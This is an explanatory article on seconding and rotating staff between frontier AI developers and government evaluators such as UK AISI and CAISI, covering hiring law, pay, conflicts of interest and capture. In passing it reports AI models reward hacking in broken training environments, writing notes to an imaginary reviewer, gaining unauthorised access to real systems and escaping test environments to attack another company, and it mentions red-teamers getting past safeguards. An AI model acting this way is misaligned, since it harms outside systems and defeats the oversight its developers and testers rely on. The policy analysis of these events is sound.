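# Rotation and secondment of staff between AI developers and government evaluators

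## Secondment, rotation and the gap between safety and capability teams

Secondment is the loan of an employee to another organisation for a fixed term, with a right or at least an expectation of return. US agencies often call this a detail. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, while public bodies in several countries test those models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Most people who know how to build such models work for the companies. Secondment comes up in AI policy because lending staff in either direction would spread that knowledge.

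Developers tend to separate capability teams, who improve models' abilities, from safety teams, whose main job is to find and reduce the models' risks. A second argument for the proposal is that this separation might lessen if people from both sides served in government for a while.

### Forms of movement

People can cross between a developer and a government evaluator on quite different terms.

| Form | Who pays | Who gives orders | Does the person return? |
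|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Usually the home employer, sometimes with repayment by the host | The host, day to day | Yes |
| Rotation | Depends on the scheme | The head of the current post | Moves on to a further post, which may be the first one again |
| Tour of duty | The government | The government | Perhaps, but with no guaranteed job |
| Permanent hire | The new employer | The new employer | No |
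| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator's own organisation | The evaluator's own organisation | Yes, having never left its payroll |

A secondment is a contract for one move, and a rotation is a planned pattern of moves, which may consist of secondments. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Whether people return matters most for the hope of narrowing the gap between safety and capability teams. A researcher who resigns to join a government tester takes knowledge to the government but brings none back to the developer.

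### What government evaluators do, and what they lack

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff run automated question sets, give models software tools and set them hacking challenges, bring in experts to probe the safeguards, and compare how well people do dangerous tasks with and without AI help. A light round takes one to two weeks from start to report, and the deepest takes several weeks.

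Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. Prompts, settings, extra training and added tools all change the result, and the institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the most a model can do. Someone who has spent a year training the model has a large advantage. The institute therefore asked developers for a version of the model without refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular technical discussions with the company teams that know the model best. Anthropic, which works with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly holds that such partnerships are most effective when the technical teams collaborate closely.

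Discussions are of limited use to outsiders, who have to know what to ask. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of what insiders see. In February 2026, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and they discarded three days of training to undo the habit. In April, they spent about a month with changes frozen to the company's reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises for reward, and flagged more than 10% of them as broken, misconfigured or open to cheating. A tester who knew which tasks had gone wrong would know much better where to probe the finished model. Anthropic published the post on 31 August, months after both events.

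Government evaluators have also had little power to insist on access to models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes of the time as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers, which got early access to models through voluntary relations with the companies. But a state evaluator can use national-security information about attackers and their methods that a company may never see, so a developer's engineer would also have something to learn from a secondment there.

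### How developers organise safety work

Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The figure is rough because it depends heavily on who counts as a safety worker, and it presumably leaves out engineers who spend half the week on safeguards. It also combines companies with very different numbers of safety staff, with some 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

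The best-known figure for computing power is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its compute to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By that August only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained at OpenAI, a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024). In October Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, while chief technology officer, frequently had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, and that staff had nine days to test the safety of the model GPT-4o before launch. OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team in October and spread the members among other teams.

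OpenAI has kept reorganising since. In February 2026 it disbanded another small team and moved its seven members to other work, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. In July it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Wired reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left the same month, and by mid-August the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior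 execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts. In both, senior staff in separate groups now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says these staff report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists above or alongside them.

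Anthropic offers a different kind of evidence because it reassigned staff without disbanding their teams. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the firm's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members returned to their usual work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company expects many of its safety goals to need similar efforts across departments.

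This is probably the closest example of the rotation that reformers have in mind, and it shows that a frontier developer can take builders off their projects for months and then return them. It's weaker evidence that the teams grew closer. The work was mostly security rather than alignment research, nobody left the company, and Anthropic's account lists technical results, such as fewer accounts with standing access to model weights, but doesn't cover what the returning engineers did differently afterwards.

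### The case for keeping safety teams separate

Chen's reasoning has considerable merit. People who sit next to the engineers hear about problems early, when changes are still easy to make. Warnings can also pile up unread with a central risk team, as The Next Web's article on Preparedness concedes. Many security organisations have moved specialists into the engineering groups for that reason.

But a safety team sometimes has to say no, which is harder when the manager who appraises its work is also responsible for the launch date. Critics of OpenAI's July change argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Having a separate, named team also makes decisions easier to trace, because regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can later ask what the team advised and who overruled it.

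In early August, after the reshuffle, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, so the merged structure could still slow development. But OpenAI has not said who made that decision, so recent events don't settle the matter.

A separate safety body does not automatically have a veto, and its independence is worth little if the chief executive can ignore it. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The index urges OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. It found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

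Secondment might get around this trade-off. It moves people and their knowledge without changing reporting lines, so a developer could in principle have engineers who understand safety work and a safety team that doesn't answer to them.

### Two gaps

A scheme can narrow one of two gaps without affecting the other. The internal gap is between safety and capability teams inside a developer, and it shows up in who hears about a problem, whose objections count and whose work leads to promotion. The external gap is between the developer and the government, and it is mainly a lack of knowledge and access.

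The incidents of summer 2026 show how a gap between a developer and its outside testers can leave security weaknesses in place. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. The company had spent the spring hardening its own systems, but it later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt practices such as having the model try to break out of the test environment, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. A seconded engineer might have introduced such practices earlier. But Anthropic concedes that it had itself been relying largely on a single layer of defence,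 so the engineer might have overlooked the same weakness.

### How secondment could narrow the internal gap

An engineer who designs reinforcement learning environments at a developer might spend a year at a government evaluator and then return to the same kind of work. Her year away could affect the gap between the developer's safety and capability teams in four ways.

The most direct benefit of seconding a capability researcher to a government evaluator is that she learns how testers get past safeguards and which behaviours worry them. When she returns, she can spot a training task that rewards cheating before anyone runs it. Previously, a safety colleague would have had to find the fault and argue for a fix. Anthropic's experience suggests why this matters. Its automated monitors flagged bad training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so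 the flawed tasks stayed in training for longer.

She also comes back with personal ties to her company's testing and safeguards staff. Evaluators deal largely with those staff, so during the year she would work with people she might otherwise meet only when they objected to something. Later she can call them early and informally, and they know to call her.

Shared standards take longer to form. UK AISI writes down its methods and the claims it expects to make before it gets a model, and it uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. An engineer who has worked under such rules is more likely than a colleague to accept a bad result as a finding rather than see it as an obstacle, and to agree with the safety team beforehand on what result should stop a launch.

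The last channel is promotion, which could change a whole company, whereas a single returning engineer among hundreds won't change much. If engineers who served in government later run capability teams, ambitious colleagues will want to go too, and after some years the people who decide on launches will have done safety work themselves. The US military uses the same incentive when it ties promotion to service alongside the other branches. But if engineers return to find that their peers were promoted while they were away, colleagues will notice and be less willing to go.

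All four channels depend on a capability worker returning to capability work after the secondment. Safety staff already know most of what a year's secondment would teach them about risk. If a capability worker stays in government, or joins the safety team on her return, the capability team learns nothing from her secondment and loses a sympathetic colleague.

Rotation may not need government involvement. Anthropic rotated its builders into security work without any outside body, and an internal rotation is quicker and keeps information inside the company. A government post could plausibly add distance from the company's deadlines and a view of threats that a single firm may lack, but these benefits have to outweigh the risks described below.

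### Why sending only safety staff could widen it

If developers could choose whom to send, they would probably send safety researchers. Safety researchers are the natural contacts for an evaluator, they often want to go, and their absence doesn't delay products.

Seconding only safety staff would widen the gap between safety and capability teams. Suppose the four companies in Olson's count lent 40 people a year. That would be nearly 11% of their 373 safety workers, but less than 0.4% of their other staff. Safety teams would be short-handed in internal arguments that they already tend to lose. Only safety staff would gain the knowledge, ties and standards that come from a year's secondment, and capability staff might come to see them as the government's people.

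*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identified part of this problem early. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. One of the institutions it considered was an AI Safety Project, an international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with its own computing power and access to developers' models by agreement. The paper warned that the Project could draw safety researchers away from companies building frontier models, when safety research may go best close to that work and developers need the expertise in-house. It proposed offering safety researchers at the companies dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project.

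In a dual appointment, unlike a secondment, the person holds both posts at once. This partly answers the worry about draining safety teams, since the researcher never fully leaves. It does little to close the gap between safety and capability teams, because the offer goes only to safety researchers. Ho and colleagues proposed that the posts be voluntary, and they gave no evidence on how such posts would affect relations inside a company. UK AISI's list of what evaluators need from developers includes model access, time and technical discussions, but doesn't mention exchanging staff.

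### Capture, leaks and judging one's own work

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. A secondee who will soon return to the developer has an obvious reason to go easy on it, and colleagues at the evaluator who hope to work there may have the same incentive. Araujo and colleagues report this worry about the institutes' closeness to industry in general, rather than about secondment specifically. They suggest transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies as protections. Leaving regulation to others helps less than it seems to, because an overly lenient test result will mislead any agency that relies on it.

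Secondments can leak information in both directions. A developer's employee seconded to an evaluator could return with a rival's secrets, because evaluators hold unreleased models from competing companies. UK AISI protects these models with named access lists and with code names for each main company and each pre-release test. The employee could also return with knowledge of the evaluator's test questions and methods, which would be more damaging for safety because the developer could then train a model to pass. To protect its questions and methods, UK AISI has sought guarantees that developers will not log its queries.

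Secondment also risks having people judge their own work. Much of an outside evaluation's value comes from the tester having no stake in the result. An engineer who helped train a model knows best how to draw out its abilities, but her verdict on it deserves the least trust. Moving her to a competitor's model would remove that conflict but create a risk of leaks. She could more safely do work that is not tied to any one company's model, such as building test software or designing new evaluations, but her inside knowledge would be less useful there.

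## How the UK AI Security Institute gets its staff

UK AISI avoids some of these conflicts by hiring people outright. Most of its senior recruits leave a company, a university or another public body to work in government for a time. This approach is the main alternative to secondment, and other governments, including Australia's, have studied it.

### Size, budget and pay

Published figures for the institute's size differ. According to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. The AI Security Institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. An undated AI Safety Institute job advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, gives a total of around 250. The newspaper's figure therefore probably covers only technical staff.

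The £360 million is presumably a total over several years, since it is more than five times the annual budget of £66 million that the institute reports. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the same yearly figure, along with a £240 million government grant made in 2025. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI, the American counterpart, receives about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget.

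Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up packages worth millions at AI companies, according to the New York Times report. The £145,000 maximum is still far above ordinary civil service pay for such work. The institute reaches it by adding a "technical talent allowance" to a normal base salary. For one post in 2024, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered a base of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000.

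The split also affects pensions. The AI Security Institute now contributes 28.97% of base salary, which on the top 2024 package would come to about £15,850, or less than 12% of total pay.

Such pay means that some engineers could earn more than the deputy director in charge of talent and operations, who would be recruiting them and could expect £81,000 to £117,800. The institute has also advertised a job working on pay and retention, at £44,620 (*AISI Pay and Reward Lead*). The new post suggests that managers worry about losing people, though it gives little indication of how many leave.

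### The exception from open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how UK AISI came to rely on these exceptions.

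The institute approached the Commission in 2024, arguing that it had to build a team quickly and couldn't find the skills elsewhere in government. The people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

The Commission and the institute settled on "class approvals", in which the Commission approves a type of role and a way of recruiting for it in advance. The institute can then fill posts within those limits without seeking approval for each candidate, but it must hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it has appointed. The Commission began with a small number of posts, allowed more once it was satisfied with the reports, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

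These safeguards are mostly about merit. An interview panel can establish that a candidate from OpenAI is an excellent engineer, but the institute can't tell from that whether she should test OpenAI's models.

The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the best-paid people who enter this way. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments to the institute between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several research and software engineers. All 15 are 24-month temporary appointments.

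### Nationality and vetting

For technical roles, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules. Some posts need no security vetting, but recent arrivals to Britain can find it hard to qualify for those that do. The two lower levels of vetting, a Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the highest, usually requires ten.

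An engineer who moves from California on a 24-month contract would thus meet the two-year requirement at about the time her contract ends. Until then she could do a great deal of testing in a post that needs no clearance, but she would probably not see much of the government's secret material on attackers. The institute hires other people from the intelligence agencies who can see that material, so it has to get its model builders and its cleared staff working together.

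### Who came, and where they went

Geoffrey Irving is the clearest case of someone moving to the institute from a developer. He led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, left DeepMind in December 2023, and joined the institute in April 2024 as a research director. He later became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he moved mainly because safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself and because senior technical people were especially scarce in work close to policy. He was also uncomfortable that safety work inside a lab speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer.

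When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer, but by 2026 he had changed his mind about this too. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls his earlier view a "bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He argues that safety teams in companies tend to choose from a narrow set of strategies, because of groupthink and because they favour work that only they can do. He still thinks that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models.

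Supporters of rotation hope government service will produce this sort of change. But Irving was already a safety researcher before he joined the institute, and he didn't return to DeepMind. He left in 2026 for family reasons, to start an alignment research non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, and planned to keep advising the institute. Some of the institute's alignment researchers joined him.

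Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer. She was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI from August 2025. She left both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

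Adam Beaumont's move to the institute was the closest to a secondment, though it did not involve a company. He was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, before becoming the institute's interim director in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He returned to a previous position at GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names Henry de Zoete, a start-up founder and long-standing government adviser on technology, as his successor. Earlier, Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founding members, left the civil service after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

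Within a year, the institute changed its director, and two leaders who had worked at OpenAI gave up their full-time roles at the institute. Both kept a connection with it, so it can still draw on their contacts and judgement. That connection does less to keep their knowledge of developers current, and Irving had already been away from DeepMind for more than two years.

### Shares, interests and later jobs

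Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic. After he joined the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion.

Under the general rule in the Civil Service Management Code, civil servants must declare any shareholdings they could further through their official position, and must follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. This could matter more to a developer's employee than the cut in salary, because much of her pay may be in shares. The problem would be even harder for a secondee who keeps her old contract, because her employer might continue to grant her shares while she tests its models or a competitor's.

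Civil servants who leave come under the Business Appointment Rules, which allow the government to impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. In October 2025, the Civil Service Commission took over independent advice on these rules and scrutiny of how departments apply them, according to its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*. A long waiting period would protect the institute's secrets, but it would be a strange thing to ask of an engineer on a two-year contract whose skills go out of date quickly, and it could put off the people the special recruitment route is meant to attract.

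A dispute in September 2026 over a different body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tested how Britain handles such ties. ARIA funds research, including AI research, with public money. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing the agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this was a clear conflict of interest. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment officials had made beforehand and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

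### Secondees in Britain and Japan

The institute's 2024 job adverts allowed successful candidates to join on a temporary contract, loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months, and its careers page still mentions secondments in describing benefits. But none of the 15 appointees on the Commission's 2025 list was a secondee.

Other public bodies on the same list did take staff on loan. The Competition and Markets Authority took 12 lawyers for five to eight months each, under a programme for lawyers from private firms. The institute's parent department at the time had a scheme to bring in digital specialists from the private sector, including people with AI skills, and used it for a post elsewhere in the department. The list leaves out lower-paid staff and anyone whose name the government withheld, so a developer's employee could have been on loan to the institute without appearing on it. Still,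 the list suggests that the institute relies on hiring by choice, because secondments were legally possible and other public bodies were using them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also borrows staff from industry.

Agreements between institutions have so far mostly favoured forms of cooperation other than secondment between developers and government evaluators. In 2025 the British and American governments promised to exchange staff between UK AISI and CAISI, which are both government testers. UK AISI also has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Researchers can work together under such an agreement while keeping their own employers, which avoids the conflicts of a secondment, but they don't spend a year inside the other organisation.

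Japan's general law on lending staff, the 1999 Act on Personnel Exchange between the Government Sector and Private Enterprises, lets ministries take on company employees for up to three years, extendable to five, on the understanding that they will go back. Ministries may not put them in posts that handle official decisions about their own company, and the National Personnel Authority oversees the scheme.

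However, Japan's AI Safety Institute is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, whose employees are not national civil servants. The Act would therefore probably not cover an engineer whom a company lent directly to the agency, and the agency would have to write similar protections into its contract with the company. The existence of the law doesn't show that any AI developer has lent staff to the institute.

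### Does hiring avoid divided loyalty?

Supporters of hiring can argue that it brings in a developer's knowledge without bringing in someone the developer still employs. UK AISI's record partly supports this. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so having former colleagues at these companies has evidently not stopped them from reporting failures. Hogarth gave up a great deal of money, and neither Irving nor Leung left for a developer.

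The fixed term weakens the argument, though. Somebody on a 24-month contract has to think about her next job fairly early on, and the best-paid offers will come from the companies whose models she is testing. A secondee's conflict of interest is easier to see, because everyone knows which company employs her, and her manager can keep her away from its models. Nobody knows which company will employ a temporary hire next, and she may not know herself. Declarations of interest deal well with shares and former employers, but poorly with hopes of a future job.

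Outsiders would also struggle to detect leniency, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reasons for this, since publishing a method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot would help people who want to cause harm. But the known record of tough findings is therefore selective.

The knowledge that recruits bring also goes out of date. A researcher who left a developer in 2024 wouldn't know which training tasks Anthropic's staff found to be broken in 2026, but a secondee fresh from the company might. The institute can replace old knowledge by recruiting again, but every couple of years it then has to find new people who will accept a large pay cut.

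How much inside knowledge a tester needs depends on the job. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team (staff who attack a model's safeguards), joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. Experience of training frontier models probably matters more for measuring the full extent of a model's abilities or judging whether a developer's safety argument is sound.

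### Voluntary access, and who hears the results

No recruitment method can make up for missing access. The institute still can't demand access, and its researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are made, according to the New York Times report. The institute, however, claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details of training, which a recent insider would know.

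Good relations with developers can still get the institute access to their models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute's reputation for technical skill, which it owes to its recruits, presumably helped it get access.

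But companies that give access voluntarily can also withdraw it, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whoever employs its staff. In September, Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

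The institute's staff reach developers' capability teams mostly indirectly. Davies's team tells a company how it got past the safeguards, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. That exchange naturally involves the people who build safeguards. The engineers who design the next training run may hear of it only if a colleague tells them, and nobody from their team has spent time at the institute and come back.

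Developers have nevertheless begun to address some of the institute's concerns. When the institute began research on AI control, which means keeping an AI system in check even if its aims are somewhat wrong, no developer had such protections in place, so the institute's researchers had to simulate them before attacking them. *Reflections on AISI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. Irving doesn't claim that the institute's work caused this, and a safety team can add a monitor without the people who train the model changing how they work.

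## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the law on borrowing staff

Like UK AISI, CAISI relies mostly on people who have left their previous employers, but it has had more trouble using recruits from developers. The White House has intervened in who runs the center and what it publishes, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own shares.

### Collin Burns and the director's post

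In April 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, chose Collin Burns as the center's director. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Within days he lost the post to Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

Press accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job before he lost it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected Fall while Burns was still in onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure. The Wall Street Journal report *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*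 (Hindustan Times) likewise says the White House abruptly asked him to resign days after he began leading the center.

Both versions could be true, since a new federal employee can easily spend the first week on onboarding. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI and was later corrected, so someone may have disputed that he had ever joined. But officials don't usually ask people to resign from posts they don't hold. Most likely Burns had formally started, and the department preferred to present his removal as a change of plan.

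MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post account that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Some officials believed this dispute explained the removal, though the Commerce Department never gave it as the reason.

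Burns had given up his job at Anthropic and had no right to return to it when he lost the government post. A secondee would have had that right, but she would also have been a current employee of a company the administration was fighting, which would not have helped her chances. The episode suggests that the government's willingness to accept a developer's staff may change from one administration to the next, or even from month to month.

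Paul Christiano's longer service shows that having worked for a developer doesn't always disqualify someone. He ran a team at OpenAI, left the company in 2021, and joined the center in 2024 as head of AI safety, in charge of designing and running tests of the most advanced models. He kept his post under the Trump administration and was still there in mid-2026. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported his appointment along with that of Rob Reich, who came as a senior adviser on public service leave from Stanford University. Reich's leave was closer to a secondment, but his employer was a university rather than a developer.

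Fall resigned as director in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, also became CAISI's acting director (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Raman was still acting director when AP published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026.

### Money, staff and independence

The center began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks among the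 center's functions.

The center received half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund in 2026, on top of its annual $10 million from Congress, according to Transformer. The British institute still has more than three times the staff. The administration's AI Action Plan gave the American center seventeen tasks, ranging from security research to tracking foreign competitors.

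The center's staff have had little job security. In early 2025 most of them were probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss than established ones, and they were preparing for cuts by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative. The office escaped the cuts because of congressional pushback, support from the technology industry and its staff's technical expertise, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Musk's company xAI had meanwhile signed an agreement to work with the office.

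The White House tightened its control over the center in 2026. In May officials had the center take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The center may not have stopped entirely, since NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But in August members of Congress were asking why the safety reports had stopped.

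In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same plan at a later stage, although AP doesn't name the office. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

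Some critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. They have a point, because the center didn't have much influence at a distance from the White House. The government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days after CAISI had apparently tested the technology, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

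Transformer also notes that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since CAISI may have passed on its findings privately. Still, UK AISI would have looked like the better host to a developer's engineer choosing where to spend a year, because her results there were more likely to reach the public and appear in the developer's safety documents.

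### How a developer's employee could join

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, mentions federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as ways to work with the center, but not loans of staff from companies. The center is looking for software engineers, AI researchers, and specialists in cyber security and biology.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. It identifies three promising hiring routes and finds that even these routinely take three to six months. The table adds two more arrangements and the general federal rules on each.

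| Route | Who pays | Permitted work | Length | Time to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agency and home employer, in shares they agree | Ordinary agency work | Up to two years, extendable by two | Three to six months |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Agency, or nobody | Specialist work that regular staff don't already do | Up to a year, renewable once, or part-time over a longer period | Three to six months |
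| Schedule A appointment | Agency | Ordinary agency work | Depends on the authority; up to four years for fellowships and exchanges | Three to six months |
| Special government employee status | Agency or nobody; an outside employer may keep paying its own salary | Depends on the appointment behind it | Up to 130 days in any 365 | Depends on the appointment behind it |
| Guest researcher | Usually the home employer | Research set out in an agreement | Set by the agreement | Varies |

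The Intergovernmental Personnel Act comes closest to an ordinary secondment. The borrowed person can remain employed by their home organisation, and the two organisations can divide the cost. The Act covers universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits, but not for-profit companies, so CAISI could use it to borrow a professor from Stanford but not an engineer from Anthropic or Google.

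Excluding companies doesn't remove every commercial interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser, used "a little-known law" to hire staff. He and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. This doesn't prove that the staff acted improperly, but it suggests that an agency should check who funds an organization that lends staff, as well as whether the organization makes a profit.

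Company employees can take expert and consultant appointments, but appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. CAISI's regular employees test models, so a consultant who simply joined a testing team could be breaking this rule. She could more safely advise on a new method or build a test that nobody at the center knows how to build.

Schedule A is a group of exceptions from the usual competitive examination for federal jobs. One exception covers exchange programmes that bring in experienced people from industry for up to four years. An engineer hired this way can do the same work as her colleagues, but the agency has to pay her whole salary. The developer can't top it up, because a separate criminal law, section 209 of title 18 of the US Code, bars regular federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. Legally, this is much closer to a tour of duty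 than to a secondment, even if the developer promises to take her back.

Special government employee status is a legal category for people an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. It is often mistaken for a way of hiring people, but it applies alongside an appointment such as a consultancy. The days need not be consecutive. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used up his 130 days in March 2026, more than a year after the administration began. Musk had the same status while DOGE was threatening the office that had an agreement with his company.

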